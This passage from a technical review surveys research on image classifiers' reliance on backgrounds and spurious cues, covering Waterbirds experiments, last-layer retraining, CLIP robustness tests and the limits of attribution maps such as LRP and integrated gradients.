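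The arithmetic of the last layer may explain this. If a background shifts the final activations towards w_j, the score of class i changes in proportion to w_i · w_j, so it rises most when the two vectors are similar. A network that adds the evidence from object and background would therefore lose accuracy as the distance between these vectors grows, but not necessarily with other measures of distance. If so, the experiment is good evidence that a background shifts the answer towards the classes it usually accompanies, but weaker evidence about "semantic" distance as a person would judge it.

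Part of the 14.5-point fall comes from the objects rather than the mismatch. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for size, placement, and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out, a fall of 9.9 points remained. Adjusting for the visible edge around the object made almost no difference. The researchers could not fully separate a mismatch in kind from a mismatch in appearance, such as an object whose colours blend into one scene and stand out in another.

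### Errors in which patches identify the object

A wrong answer on an unusual background could mean that the network lacks usable information about the object, or that it has the information but does not use it. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of error in ViT-B/16. For 75,000 of their pictures, they applied the network's last layer separately to the vector of each of the 196 patches to get a class prediction from each vector.

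The network classified 57.2% of the pictures correctly. In another 14.1%, the final answer was wrong although at least 20 patches gave exactly the right class. These cases made up a third of all the errors, and the right class was usually in second place. The class token and the patches moved together towards the object's class up to the second-to-last layer. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards it, but the class token moved away.

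The number of patches that give the object's class does not show where the object is. Objects covered about 10% of the picture on average, or about 20 patches, but in pictures where the right answer had strong support, about 142 patches gave the object's class. Attention must therefore have carried that information into patches of pure background. In the near misses, only about 54 patches gave the object's class. The class was encoded in these cases but did not determine the answer.

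Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule to test how many of the errors could be corrected. It replaces the network's first choice with its second when the two scores are close, the patches supporting the second choice form a tighter cluster, and the two classes are far apart by the distance measure described above. The rule corrected 4,705 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 5.7 points.

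However, the rule's thresholds were chosen on the same 75,000 pictures used to test it, so the figure is probably too high for new pictures. The same rule gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers. One of these averages its patches instead of using a class token, so the class token cannot be the only cause.

These near misses also explain little of the fall in accuracy with distance. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, few or no patches gave the object's class. Nobody has run an equivalent analysis on the CNNs in the study, so it is unclear whether the same failure occurs in them.

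### Pretraining without labels

The evidence from DINOv2 does not show that pretraining without labels reduces a network's dependence on backgrounds, although such pretraining never teaches it to associate grass with the label "cow". On ImageNet-9, Aniraj and colleagues measured a background gap of 6.0 points for the base-size DINOv2 transformer, which scored 93.1% on Mixed-Same and 87.1% on Mixed-Rand. This gap is larger than those of modern CNNs and transformers trained only on ImageNet. An ImageNet-only transformer of the same size scored 92.4% and 87.9%, a gap of about 4.5 points.

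The difference is small, and about half of it comes from DINOv2's better performance when the background fitted the object. The large DINOv2 model had a gap of 5.3 points but still scored 90.2% on random backgrounds, slightly above the 89.4% of a large transformer trained only on ImageNet. DINOv2 also learned from a different and broader set of images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training without labels.

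How a network is trained after pretraining can matter more than the pretraining itself. Aniraj and colleagues trained DINOv2 to tell 200 bird species apart and tested it on the same species against misleading backgrounds. With the network frozen, accuracy was 89.2% on ordinary photographs and 76.6% on the misleading ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary photographs to 91.6% but lowered it to 68.4% on the misleading ones. On the two-class Waterbirds task, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 95.8%, perhaps because the Waterbirds training set includes some birds on the wrong background.

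*LeVLJEPA* compares training objectives much more cleanly. Its three networks have the same ViT-B/16 architecture and were trained on the same number of samples from the same 92 million captioned pictures. The InfoNCE objective, which CLIP uses, moves each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. SigLIP classifies each pairing of picture and caption separately as matched or mismatched. LeVLJEPA, the new method, predicts the caption's vector from the picture's and vice versa, without using mismatched pairs.

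| Objective | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 17.2 | 11.3 |

The paper concludes that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds, and its accuracy does fall the least from Original to Mixed-Rand. However, SigLIP has a slightly smaller background gap, a measure that excludes most of the damage from pasting. The gaps differ by at most one point, and the paper gives no margin of error for any of these figures, so the choice of training objective seems to matter little here.

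All three gaps are about twice DINOv2's, but this does not show that training on captions is worse than DINOv2's training. The classifiers on top of these three networks learned only the nine broad classes, and Xiao and colleagues found that nine-class training produces larger gaps than training on all of ImageNet.

### CLIP and the choice of test pictures

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each label, so it needs no training on the labelled set. It had done well on many robustness tests, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers had usually built those tests around the mistakes of ImageNet-trained networks. Their own test, CounterAnimal, uses unedited photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models were much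 less accurate on the uncommon group, while the same backgrounds had limited influence on ImageNet models.

This comparison has the reverse bias. CounterAnimal's two groups are based on CLIP's accuracy, so they include the backgrounds on which CLIP makes more mistakes. A test built from one family's mistakes tends to favour the other family. For this reason, Li chose the hard pairings with half of the networks and measured the drop on the other half.

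The two groups differ in more than background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a difference in CLIP's accuracy remained after the scenery was removed by cropping around the animal and making the background grey. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to count the errors that backgrounds cause. They grouped the patches of each picture into clusters, blocked attention to one cluster at a time, and recorded how much the picture's match with CLIP's chosen label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the clusters that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal.

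CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the uncommon group. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% and 7.3% of these mistakes, respectively, or about 2.0 and 3.4 in every 100 pictures. By this measure, backgrounds explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

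The true share of errors caused by the background is probably higher. The method detects regions that supported the wrong label, so it misses errors caused by the absence of a helpful background. If CLIP relies on snow to distinguish a polar bear from other bears, misclassifying a polar bear on grass will appear to be a confusion between similar animals.

CLIP appears to do better in tests of the opposite mistake, a false alarm caused by background alone. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well networks distinguish pictures of a class from pictures that contain only something associated with it, and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers. CLIP's low accuracy on the empty backgrounds of ImageNet-OOC1k also suggests that it is less prone to false alarms. Both results are compatible with those from CounterAnimal, which tests for misses.

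### Comparisons at equal data, size and accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled test than CounterAnimal by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. They ran 18 CLIP-type networks on the resulting 33,000 pictures. Several networks share training data, which makes it possible to vary one factor at a time. The final column gives background-driven errors as a share of all errors.

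| What varies | Network | Training data | Accuracy | Background-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% |
| Size | ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% |
| Size | ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| Patch width | ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% |
| Patch width | ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% |
| Patch width | ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% |
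| Patch width | ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% |
| Data | ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| Data | ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% |

With the data held equal, larger networks made slightly fewer errors, but backgrounds accounted for about the same share of them. Elsewhere, size does seem to help. *From What to How* and Wang and colleagues both report that larger CLIP models are more robust to spurious features. In ImageNet-OOC1k, the small ViT lost about 14 points with distance and the base model about 9. But the small model was also 11 points less accurate overall, and a less accurate network can lose more correct answers without responding more strongly to the background. These results don't show that size has an effect apart from accuracy.

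Patch width is a more promising explanation. The two DataComp networks have almost the same accuracy, but the one with 32-pixel patches has a much higher share of background-driven errors. Moayeri and colleagues found lower RFS with wider patches, and in ImageNet-OOC1k ViT-B/32 lost 14 points with distance, while ViT-B/16 lost 9. This could be because a wide patch is more likely to mix object and scenery in one vector. However, OpenAI's two networks differ slightly in the other direction, although Agarwal and colleagues call the advantage of small patches consistent.

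The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training is the best controlled. In the RIVAL10 study, both kinds of ResNet were trained on the same ImageNet images and classified clean images with more than 90% accuracy, but the adversarially trained ones had a much lower RFS. For BiT networks of the same size, more pretraining data clearly improved results on Waterbirds, but it also raised average accuracy.

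No comparison of CNNs with transformers holds everything else equal. The transformer that led on Waterbirds also had higher accuracy, and on ImageNet-OOC1k, ResNet-50's loss of about 10 points with distance fell between those of the small and base ViTs. A better comparison may now be possible because Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained smaller transformers and ConvNeXt CNNs to reproduce the outputs of the same 7-billion-parameter network, which they had trained without labels.

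## Training networks on backgrounds planted by the experimenter

An experimenter who pastes in the backgrounds can choose how often each object appears with each kind of background, which nobody did for the training images of published classifiers. For example, they can train one network on birds whose backgrounds match the label 95% of the time and another on the same birds with backgrounds assigned at random. If the first network makes more mistakes on unusual backgrounds, the correlation between background and label caused the extra mistakes, because nothing else changed.

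### Waterbirds

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the most widely used dataset of this kind. The birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and the land and water scenes come from another collection, Places. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The training counts below come from Roder and Schweighofer (2026), *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, and the test counts come from Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*.

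| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The scenery matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Average accuracy can hide failures in the minority groups, where the scenery doesn't match, depending on how the experimenter computes it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, weight each test group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for about 1% of the average. They report an average of 98.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Roder and Schweighofer take the plain average over the test set, where half the birds have the wrong scenery, and report 93.6%. Both papers report a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

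Le and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation between bird type and background by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of minority pictures. They then tested it on the same birds against both land and water backgrounds.

| Minority share of each class in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
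| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

When background and bird type were uncorrelated in training, changing the background made almost no difference to accuracy. When the usual 5% of training birds were on mismatched backgrounds, changing the background lowered accuracy on waterbirds by 45 points. Accuracy on waterbirds was only 83 to 84% even without the correlation, probably because the training set has three times as many landbirds. Backgrounds therefore explain only part of a low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

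The bottom row also contains evidence that the network used the birds. A network that relied on scenery alone would classify a landbird on water correctly only when it misclassified the water as land. The tested network's 94% accuracy on waterbirds over water suggests that this would happen about 6% of the time, but it classified 34% of the landbirds on water correctly.

### Retraining only the last layer

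A network that misclassifies minority pictures may be unable to tell the birds apart, or it may encode the difference but give more weight to the background. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues first tested ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet on the same birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Training pictures | Tested with scenery | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
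| Scenery matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Scenery matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Scenery matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a minority picture could tell the birds apart once the scenery was removed. The scores with scenery should be read with caution, because the network trained on grey (bottom row) scored about the same there as the network trained at 95%, even though it had no link between scenery and label to learn. Unfamiliar clutter can apparently lower the score as much as a learned correlation does.

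Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background, with the bird as the misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when the bird matched the background in 95% of training images and 36.1% when it matched in all of them. These figures are close to those for the original task, so on this dataset the networks showed no particular bias toward backgrounds.

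In their main experiment, they train a network on the unbalanced data as usual, without altering the pictures, then replace its last layer with a linear probe of its final activations (2,048 numbers per picture). They fit the probe on about 500 held-out pictures drawn equally from the four groups, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

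This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The new layer can only recombine the activations it receives, so those activations must already have contained the information that separates the birds. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when it matches the bird in most images.

A network with two final activations shows how this can happen. One activation, c, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The other, b, is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The network computes the score w_c·c + w_b·b and classifies the image as "waterbird" if the score is positive.

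| Picture | c | b | Score with weights 1 and 1.5 | Score with weights 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.8 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2.5 | −1.2 |

The activations encode the bird perfectly in both cases, and only the weights differ. As in the one-weight model of cows and grass, training on the unbalanced data pushes the background weight towards a large value (about 2.2 if w_c stays at 1), while training on balanced data pushes it towards 0.

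Real networks' scores come close to this sum. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores for a whole Waterbirds picture were roughly its scores for the bird on a grey background plus its scores for the scene without the bird.

Worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a trained network encodes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network with ten times their usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and its worst-group accuracy was 24.1%. Retraining the last layer raised that accuracy to 88.0%.

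*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% with ordinary training to 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, the group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinarily trained network 91.1%. Group DRO had improved how the last layer weighed the bird without improving how well the earlier layers encoded it.

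### Where the bird features came from

All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have been able to tell the birds apart before training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a pretrained ResNet-50 using balanced images, without using the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first fine-tuned the network on Waterbirds. For a large ConvNeXt with more pretraining, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The experiments are good evidence that training on correlated backgrounds leaves existing bird features in place, but much weaker evidence about whether such training can create them.

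When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 53.9%. They attribute this poor result to the small training set. CelebA is a larger dataset of faces. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. There, retraining the last layer of a network that had not been pretrained raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

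Their Dominoes pictures give a cleaner test of what training adds. The top half of each picture is an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is harder to classify and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half determines the label, and the top half matches that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures. The networks start from random weights. At 95% and 99%, a linear classifier using the network's activations could identify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on bottom halves alone.

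When the top digit predicted the label in 100% of training images, the networks relied on it and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A linear classifier trained on their activations could still classify the bottom half quite well in two of the three datasets, but this doesn't show that the networks had learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained control networks on the top digits alone. A linear classifier on those networks' activations could distinguish 7 from 9 with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1%, and cars from trucks with 61.4%. The networks trained on both halves clearly beat the controls only on the digits. So when a spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, training may teach a network little or nothing about the object.

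Retraining the last layer does not remove the focus on the background either. Le and colleagues used attribution maps to estimate how much of each final unit's focus fell on the background. In a ResNet-18, retraining set about half of the last layer's weights to zero and raised worst-group accuracy from 46% to 82%, but the average share of focus on the background fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. In a vision transformer, it stayed at 0.14 while worst-group accuracy rose from 66% to 86%. The maps are imperfect, but the result suggests that retraining changes how the last layer combines the units more than which kinds of unit it uses.

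Izmailov and colleagues also used the retraining test to compare architectures across 78 networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Networks with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, whether they were CNNs or transformers. Before retraining, the large ConvNeXt scored 88.9% on the worst group, almost the same as the 89.3% that Ghosal and colleagues had reported for ViT-B/16. This similarity weakens the case that attention itself protects against background reliance, although the two networks differ in size.

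### How easy and hard features affect each other

In the Dominoes pictures with perfect correlation, the top and bottom halves predict the label equally well, yet the networks used only the top. Which features a network uses therefore depends on both how well they predict the label (their predictivity) and how easily training can extract them from the picture (their availability). Hermann and Lampinen found synthetic cases in which networks failed to represent some predictive features at all. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that many practical datasets are less extreme.

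Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, replaced pictures with strings of +1s and −1s so that they could set the difficulty of each feature exactly. In their parity task, the core feature is the product of, for example, ten positions, and the spurious feature is the product of four others. The label always equals the core feature, and the spurious feature agrees with it in a chosen share of the examples. Parity is hard to learn because flipping any one of the multiplied positions reverses the answer, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of those positions.

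They trained a small network with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples so that it couldn't memorise the exceptions. They report four findings.

- A spurious feature delays the learning of the core feature, and the delay is longer when the spurious feature is simpler or its correlation with the label is stronger. The correlation had little effect up to a threshold, after which training time rose sharply. Even at 99% agreement the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but when training data were limited, slower learning led to worse accuracy.
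- Different hidden units learned the two features. Some put most of their weight on the spurious positions and kept it there, while others gradually shifted their weight to the core positions.
- The network does not always learn the spurious feature first and the core feature afterwards. In a second task, where each feature was built up from simpler parts, it learned both at the same time. This is a problem for methods that look for minority examples among a network's early mistakes.
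- The spurious feature remains encoded after the network has learned the core feature. When the correlation is strong, the last-layer weights attached to it also stay stable.

Because the units are separate, last-layer retraining could work simply by reducing the weights of the spurious units. Qiu and colleagues report that this reduction accounts for most of the improvement on image datasets too.

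Le and colleagues studied networks trained on photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured calibration patch appears only beside benign lesions. Some units of a ResNet-18 focused mainly on the patch and others on the lesion, but many switched between the two from picture to picture. Disconnecting the units that focused most on the patch raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%, whereas retraining the last layer raised it to 71%. They could not find a clear set of patch units in a vision transformer. Image networks therefore seem to separate the two features partly, and less neatly than Qiu's small networks do.

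### The learning rate

The learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, also affects which feature a network uses. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data with several planted correlations and found that higher learning rates reduced reliance on the spurious feature. One dataset contained handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 97.5% of the training images. A ResNet-18's accuracy on test images without this correlation ranged from 68% to 92%, depending on the learning rate.

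Their explanation is that early in training, a network tends to classify images by the simple spurious feature, so it gets most minority images wrong. Large steps make its scores grow quickly, which makes those wrong predictions more confident, and cross-entropy loss is high for confident wrong predictions. If the predicted class's score exceeds the other's by k, the loss is log(1 + e^k) for a wrong prediction and log(1 + e^−k) for a right one. Suppose 5% of the images are in the minority and the network gets exactly those wrong. They contribute 18% of the total loss when k is 1, but more than 97% when k is 5. The next updates then depend mostly on the minority images, much as if the experimenter had added more of them.

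In the experiments, accuracy was higher when minority images' peak share of the loss during training was larger. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate could affect both separately. Most of the evidence also comes from small synthetic images, though Barsbey and colleagues report a similar trend for a Swin Transformer on Waterbirds. On CIFAR photographs with no planted correlation, attribution maps showed less weight on the background at higher learning rates.

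Learning rate had no clear effect in Kirichenko and colleagues' runs on Waterbirds, but they tested a much narrower range. Tripling the rate raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 76.5% without data augmentation and lowered it from 74.9% to 71.5% with augmentation.

### Training with no minority images

If every waterbird in the training set is on water, the label "waterbird" fits the scenery as well as the bird, and the pictures and labels alone don't show which one the experimenter meant. Roder and Schweighofer supplied that information by marking which parts of 287 training pictures contained the bird, which took one person about four hours.

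They trained a second network on these markings to separate birds from scenery in the whole training set. They then filled the holes in the scenery with an inpainting program, pasted the birds onto randomly chosen scenes, and trained a classifier on the resulting images. The table compares this classifier's worst-group accuracy with that of other methods.

| Method | ResNet-50, with minority images | ResNet-50, without | ViT, with minority images | ViT, without |
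|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

When training used swapped backgrounds, including the original minority images made almost no difference. The birds and scenes were the same as in ordinary training, apart from some resizing, shifting and rotation of the birds. Both the transformer and the CNN therefore relied on scenery mainly because of how the training set paired birds with scenes. The ordinary ViT's lower scores are weak evidence about architecture, because Roder and Schweighofer did not tune its training settings separately.

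Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that last-layer retraining fell to 15.1% because it lacked data that would make the last layer use information about the birds, not because the network failed to encode them. They also trained a ResNet-50 without minority images, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. When they then fitted its last layer on balanced pictures, which included minority images, accuracy rose to 89.9%, so the activations contained enough information about the birds.

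More variety in the training pictures does not help if it leaves the pairing intact. Roder and Schweighofer also tried heavy augmentation, which blends pictures, pastes rectangles from one into another and changes their colours. Without minority images, it lowered the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Izmailov and colleagues saw a related problem when they blanked out random rectangles. They suggest that a rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, and that when the bird is hidden, the network can lower its loss only by using the background.

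## Attribution maps as evidence of background use

An attribution map requires only a trained network and a photograph, so it is easier to produce than a set of cut-outs or a second network trained on different backgrounds. When the map's highest scores on a photograph of a cow fall on the grass, people usually conclude that the network relies on grass. Experimenters have checked such conclusions on networks deliberately trained to rely on a cue or to ignore it, with mostly discouraging results.

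### How the maps are computed

The input gradient of pixel i is |∂z_c/∂x_i|, where x_i is the pixel's value and z_c is the network's score for class c. Training uses the same kind of derivative, but with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. The input gradient measures how the score reacts to a tiny change in the pixel, and this can miss features that matter. Suppose a score depends on the amount of grass g as min(g, 1), and a photograph has g = 2. Slightly more or less grass changes nothing, so the gradient is 0, yet removing all the grass would lower the score by 1. (SmoothGrad, a variant, averages the gradients over many copies of the picture with random noise added.)

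Integrated gradients solves this problem by fading the photograph in from a baseline picture x̄, usually black, and averaging the gradients along the way:

M_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_c(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα.

In the grass example, with a baseline of no grass, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the change in g, 2, gives 1, the full effect of the grass. Over a whole picture, the scores add up to z_c(x) − z_c(x̄). But because of the factor (x_i − x̄_i), a pixel that is the same in both pictures scores zero, so with a black baseline no black pixel can look important.

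Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the rule for the relevance R_i of unit i as

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j,

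where z_ij is the amount that unit i adds to the sum computed by unit j in the layer above (i's activation times the connecting weight). If a unit received 3 from a patch of grass and 1 from a muzzle, three-quarters of its relevance goes to the grass. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost nothing, and LRP-αβ distributes positive and negative contributions separately.

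Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. For each filter k, it averages the derivative of the class score over all positions in the filter's map A^k, which gives a weight a_k. The result is ReLU(Σ_k a_k A^k), which is positive where patterns that favour the class occur. In a ResNet-50, the resulting map has 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel picture, and Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the picture. Each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, which can easily include both a cow's leg and the grass beside it.

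Vision transformers allow a more direct measurement, in which an experimenter discards the patch vectors, or tokens, of a region, reruns the network and records how far the class score falls. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar with CLIP by blocking attention to one cluster of patches at a time. Discarding tokens avoids filling the region with black or grey, but the network still receives a kind of incomplete image it may never have seen in training. The method can also understate the importance of redundant features. If sky and runway are each enough for the network to answer "airplane", removing only one of them barely changes the score.

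### The horse and the copyright tag

In the best-known discovery made with attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to a horse classifier and found that, in some pictures, the relevance was concentrated on a photographer's copyright tag that appeared with horses in the training data. They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from predicting "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the car a horse. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than deep networks, but later work on deep networks often cites the case.

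Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced a way to find such cases without inspecting thousands of maps by eye, called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Delzer and Bender describe the steps. The experimenter computes an LRP map h_i for every picture of a class, then the similarity of each map to its nearest neighbours,

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²),

with zero for all other pairs. These similarities form a matrix S, and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues give each picture a few coordinates, and pictures with closely linked maps end up near one another. An ordinary clustering algorithm then separates the groups, and a person looks at examples from each group to work out what the classifier was responding to.

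In Delzer and Bender's illustration, half of the handwritten zeros in the training set are red, while all other digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clusters, which they interpret as recognition by colour and by shape. Their interpretation may well be right, but red and white zeros might produce different maps whatever the network had learned. The same doubt applies to the copyright tag. Editing the pictures showed that the classifier used the tag, but nobody had checked whether a classifier that ignored it would have produced a similar map.

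### Cues planted in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made that comparison using cues they had planted. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of arthritic knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the patient's stage of growth. They attached one artificial signal, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to a single class.

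To measure how much a network relied on the signal, the experimenters added it to pictures that the network had assigned to another class and counted how often the answer switched to the signal's class. They labeled a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three signals. They therefore knew which networks used the signal before looking at any explanation.

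They tested three kinds of explanation. The attribution maps were input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which sends derivatives backwards only where they are positive. Concept activation (TCAV) requires the user to collect pictures that contain a concept, such as a tag. A linear probe separates the model's activations on these pictures from its activations on others, and the derivative of the class score along the probe's direction measures how sensitive the class is to the concept. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much the loss on a test picture would change if each were given more weight in training. If the top-ranked pictures for a tagged X-ray all have tags, the tag is probably affecting the prediction. The ranking picks out whole pictures, so the user still has to notice what they have in common.

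The table shows the structural similarity between the attribution maps and an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands with tag, spurious network | Hands with tag, normal network | Dogs with tag, spurious network | Dogs with tag, normal network | Hands with blur, spurious network |
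|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network than for the spurious one. Someone who looked only at maps of tagged dogs would suspect both networks of relying on the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for spurious networks but also some of the worst false alarms. Earlier work found that methods of this type barely respond to changes in a network's later layers, which may explain these results.

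The blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew to look for it. An appendix table in the same paper gives far higher similarities for hand X-rays with blur (0.49 to 0.92), so the size of this failure is uncertain. Some failure is still to be expected, because a blurred background covers most of the picture, and a map that highlights it can't show whether the background's content or its blurriness affected the answer.

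An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may never look at a tagged picture. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on pictures without the signal. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation, and they conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning. The lower scores show that the maps differed, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison between two normal networks, whose maps may also differ.

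Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms. It did not detect the blur, and the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, did not indicate a problem. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

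In a final experiment, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not recommended) to 5 (definitely recommended). The median rating for spurious classifiers was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw any of the explanations, so the explanations made people somewhat more cautious. Warning participants about possible spurious signals left the median at 3 for SmoothGrad and influence functions but lowered it to 2 for concept activation, the only condition in which participants rejected these classifiers.

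### Signs that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations might contain the necessary information even if people fail to notice it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations contain no usable information about which type of network produced them.

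For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the judge on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was at least 98% accurate even on pictures that did not contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where the researchers could see no clue.

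They also found that the earlier measures barely distinguished random noise from attribution maps designed to be perfect. The similarity between a "spurious" and a "normal" map was 0.996 for noise and 0.991 for the perfect maps. Their judge separated the two cases easily, with an accuracy of 51% on noise and 82% on the perfect maps.

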